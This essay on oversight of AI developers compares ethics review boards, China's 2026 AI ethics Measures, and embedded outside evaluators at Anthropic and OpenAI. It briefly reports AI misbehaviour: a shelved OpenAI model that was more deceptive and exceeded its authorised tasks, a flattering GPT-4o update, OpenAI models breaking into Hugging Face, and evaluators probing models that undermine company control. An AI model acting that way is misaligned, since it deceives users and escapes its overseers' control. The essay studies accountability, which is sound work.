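A commercial board has customers instead of an employer. A drug company chooses the board, pays its fee, and can take its next trial to another board. The Government Accountability Office demonstrated the risk in 2009 by inventing a medical device company and a surgical gel and sending a fake protocol to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and one approved it, and a real company would have needed only one approval.

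Commercial boards reply that they charge the same fee whatever they decide. They also have no colleagues among the researchers, which is an advantage over a university board. But they still have a reason to keep regular customers happy. In 2002 the FDA considered making companies tell a board about earlier reviews of the same study, but it dropped the idea in 2006, so a board may not know that another has already refused. These problems matter more now that independent boards handle a larger share of reviews. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that their share of reviews of new-drug studies had risen from about a quarter in 2012 to nearly half in 2021.

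An AI company that hires its own auditor can, like the drug company, look for one that will approve its product.

### Ethics committees inside AI companies

Some AI companies voluntarily review their own research on people. Microsoft Research has its own review board, registered with the federal government. Google DeepMind has an ethics committee for research on human behaviour that includes outside academics.

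Both review only studies. If a DeepMind team wants to pay 500 people to negotiate with a model, the committee can ask for a clearer consent form or better pay. Executives and internal safety groups, not the committee, decide whether Google may put the same model into a product for hundreds of millions of people.

A company can also ignore a committee it created. In 2022 the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, advised against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon soon announced that it was developing such drones anyway, to stop school shootings. Nine members of the board resigned and the company paused the project, so the members had some influence, but only by giving up their seats.

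Many AI researchers have worked without any visible ethics review. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to analyze every paper from two leading conferences, NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and AAAI from 2021 to 2023. About 9% of the papers involved collecting new data from people.

| Conference | Reported independent ethics review | Reported consent | Reported paying participants |
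|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 53.6% | 43.8% | 33.6% |
| AAAI | 9.9% | 2.6% | 19.5% |
| Weighted average | 25.8% | 17.5% | 24.6% |

These figures include only what researchers reported, and some teams probably had a review but didn't mention it. The NeurIPS checklist for authors includes questions about research on people, which may explain part of its lead. The count is also several years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on the same scale.

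McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, describes two further problems with research inside companies. Developers pay large numbers of crowd workers to label data and rate models' answers, but researchers disagree about whether these workers are research participants. The Association for Computational Linguistics' checklist treats them as separate from research participants. Someone may therefore spend weeks reading violent text so that a chatbot can learn to avoid it, without any ethics review of the work. Companies may also ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, whose legal language may deter them from reporting harm even when the agreements allow it.

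### China's Measures for AI ethics review

In China, ethics review of AI development is a legal duty for companies as well as universities. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial Measures on April 3, 2026, effective immediately, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The Measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order, health or the environment.

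Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies doing such work must set up a committee, give it staff, offices and money, and make sure it can act independently. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The Measures follow the membership rules in China's 2023 general rules on science ethics, which require at least seven members, some from outside the organisation. At least five must attend a full review meeting.

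An organisation without an adequate committee must send its projects to a service centre, which local authorities or government departments may set up. A centre can sell training and advice as well as reviews, but it cannot carry out both the first and second reviews of the same project.

Suppose a company wants to build software that sets patients' insulin doses without a doctor. The project leader applies with a plan that covers the algorithm, the data, the tests and the intended users, along with a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a signed promise to follow the rules. The committee then assesses six areas:

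- **Human well-being:** whether the project has scientific and social value, and whether its risks are reasonable given its benefits.
- **Fairness:** whether the training data and design are reasonable, and what the team has done to prevent discrimination.
- **Control:** whether the system can cope with extreme situations, whether users can intervene, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies.
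- **Transparency:** whether the team discloses the system's purpose, workings and risks.
- **Accountability:** whether logs make it possible to trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- **Privacy:** whether the team protects personal data well enough.

The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. If it refuses, the applicant has three working days to appeal, and if the appeal succeeds, a new decision is due within seven more. Two members can handle a case if its risks are no higher than those of daily life, but it goes to full review if they have any doubt or disagree. In a public emergency, the committee should generally decide within 72 hours.

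The insulin software would need a second review, because the government keeps a list of high-risk work that outside experts must also examine. The list has three entries: systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people; and highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake. The second entry probably reflects the government's concern for political control as much as for users' safety. Government bodies organise the experts, who also have 30 days, and the committee bases its final decision on their opinion.

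After approving a project, the committee should normally check it again at least every 12 months, or every six months for work on the list. It can suspend or end the project if the risks have changed.

On paper, a Chinese committee has a much wider remit than an American board. It has to consider whether an algorithm will treat its eventual users fairly, a question that the clause on long-range effects largely prevents American boards from considering. Geopolitechs compares the continuing checks to the regulation of medicines.

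Several features weaken the system. The company still appoints and funds the committee that first reviews its work. A project can skip the outside experts if other rules, such as those on generative AI services, already require registration, filing or approval and cover ethics. China's public chatbots already have to go through such a filing, so the experts may never review the products most like ChatGPT. The Measures also set no penalties of their own. They refer violations to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress, so it is unclear what consequences a company would face if its committee approved everything.

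There is little public evidence of how the committees behave. They must file annual reports on a government platform, but the Measures do not require anyone to publish them. The most useful figures would be how many projects committees have refused or suspended, and how often the experts disagreed with a company's own committee.

### Outside evaluators in the United States

American companies have begun to give outsiders access by agreement. Anthropic has given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, lists four partners: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its agreement in detail. Anthropic and OpenAI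 are also among the six companies that will hire outside auditors by December 31 under an accord with the White House, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Each company |
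| Who pays | METR took no payment for its October assessment, but used Anthropic's models free | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Each company |
| Who may publish | METR, subject to redactions by Anthropic | The assessors, subject to redactions by OpenAI | Likely to depend on the contract |
| Who can halt a release | Anthropic | OpenAI | The company |

For the first assessment under these terms, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took about six months of work for one person.

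METR published its main conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and it agreed beforehand on the categories of information it may remove. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

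Redaction matters more for AI evaluators who can't block a release than for review boards. A board reads confidential protocols and publishes almost nothing, but it can still protect people by refusing to approve a study. These evaluators have to persuade the public, other researchers or the government, who must take the evaluators' word for any evidence that is redacted.

METR has at least shown that it will disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably have left that out. But the review appeared on November 5, nearly four months after July 15.

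Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR declined payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest but not those created by friendships or the fear of losing access.

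#### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's assessors work under tighter limits. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its six-week pilot does not provide comparable access. Transluce's staff can read a model's raw reasoning, some of OpenAI's internal tests, and many records from earlier training. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

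Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

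Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. That gap is serious because employees had discussed their doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update in a Slack channel. Assessors who saw only the test results would have had little reason to object. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

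The partners also differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's role is mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers understand what happens inside their models, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but it would be hard to call an auditor independent if its client might buy it.

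Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its full, unredacted report. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns. Transluce could therefore stop a release indirectly by convincing the committee. However, the committee's members are directors of the organisation they oversee, so the decision would still be internal.

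#### The White House accord

The accord of September 2026 extends outside review to companies that had promised less of it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The other signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically, as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

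The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but Stan reports that the standards for their internal controls are due only in January. The first AI auditors may therefore have to sign contracts before anyone has settled what they will check. Financial auditors, by contrast, check a company's accounts against existing rules that the company did not write.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is still good. The government's fake surgical gel was one way of auditing the auditors. Officials could similarly give several firms the same records from an invented AI company, with a serious fault hidden in them, and see which firms find it.

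It's also unclear how much the accord will add at companies that already work with evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four assessors as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. If the White House accepts that, OpenAI may not need to hire anyone new. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Until it does, an auditor who finds a dangerous fault can report it and perhaps resign, but the accord gives them no power to keep the model off the market.

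### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes stop their own releases. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

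This is good evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine release decisions. OpenAI had a finished model, a release date and strong competitors, but it based the decision on its own tests. It had earlier released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

The delay is much weaker evidence that companies can do without outside authority. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and no outsider had to agree. The decision came two months after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and the news appeared the day before the White House accord. Releasing a model known to be deceptive would have been very damaging that month, and nobody can tell what the company would have done in a quieter one. The delay to the product line as a whole was also short, since a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

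One refusal tells outsiders little unless they know how many models passed, and how narrowly. A review board has to keep records of its decisions, which federal officials can inspect. To judge OpenAI similarly, an outsider would need a list of its release decisions, with the test results and the thresholds it had set beforehand. The embedded assessors could help compile this list, but Transluce's agreement forbids it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That would include a shelved model, so the public would still depend on OpenAI to explain a decision not to release, which is the most important kind to check.

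### What a power to halt releases would need

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is most useful for showing what the arrangement lacks. American national banks pay fees that support their federal supervisor, but a bank cannot choose its examiners, send them home or cut their pay, and the supervisor can order it to stop an unsafe practice. Industry funding does less harm to independence when no single company can withhold it. AI developers could likewise pay a levy to a public body that would assign evaluators to each of them. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

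There are reasonable objections to giving evaluators a veto straight away. METR's team at Anthropic was tiny, and a veto would let a few people at a nonprofit decide when hundreds of millions could use a product. They would be unelected and hard to hold responsible for a mistaken delay. Companies currently grant access voluntarily, and they might share as little as possible with evaluators who could stop a release. A law that created the veto would therefore have to guarantee access, just as the Common Rule makes researchers submit the whole protocol.

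A temporary hold would avoid some of these problems. An evaluator who found a serious fault could delay the release for, say, two weeks. The company would have to answer the objection in writing, and a regulator would decide whether to extend the delay. Similarly, a drug company that ignores its data monitoring committee's advice to stop a trial can expect to explain itself to the FDA when it asks for permission to sell the drug.
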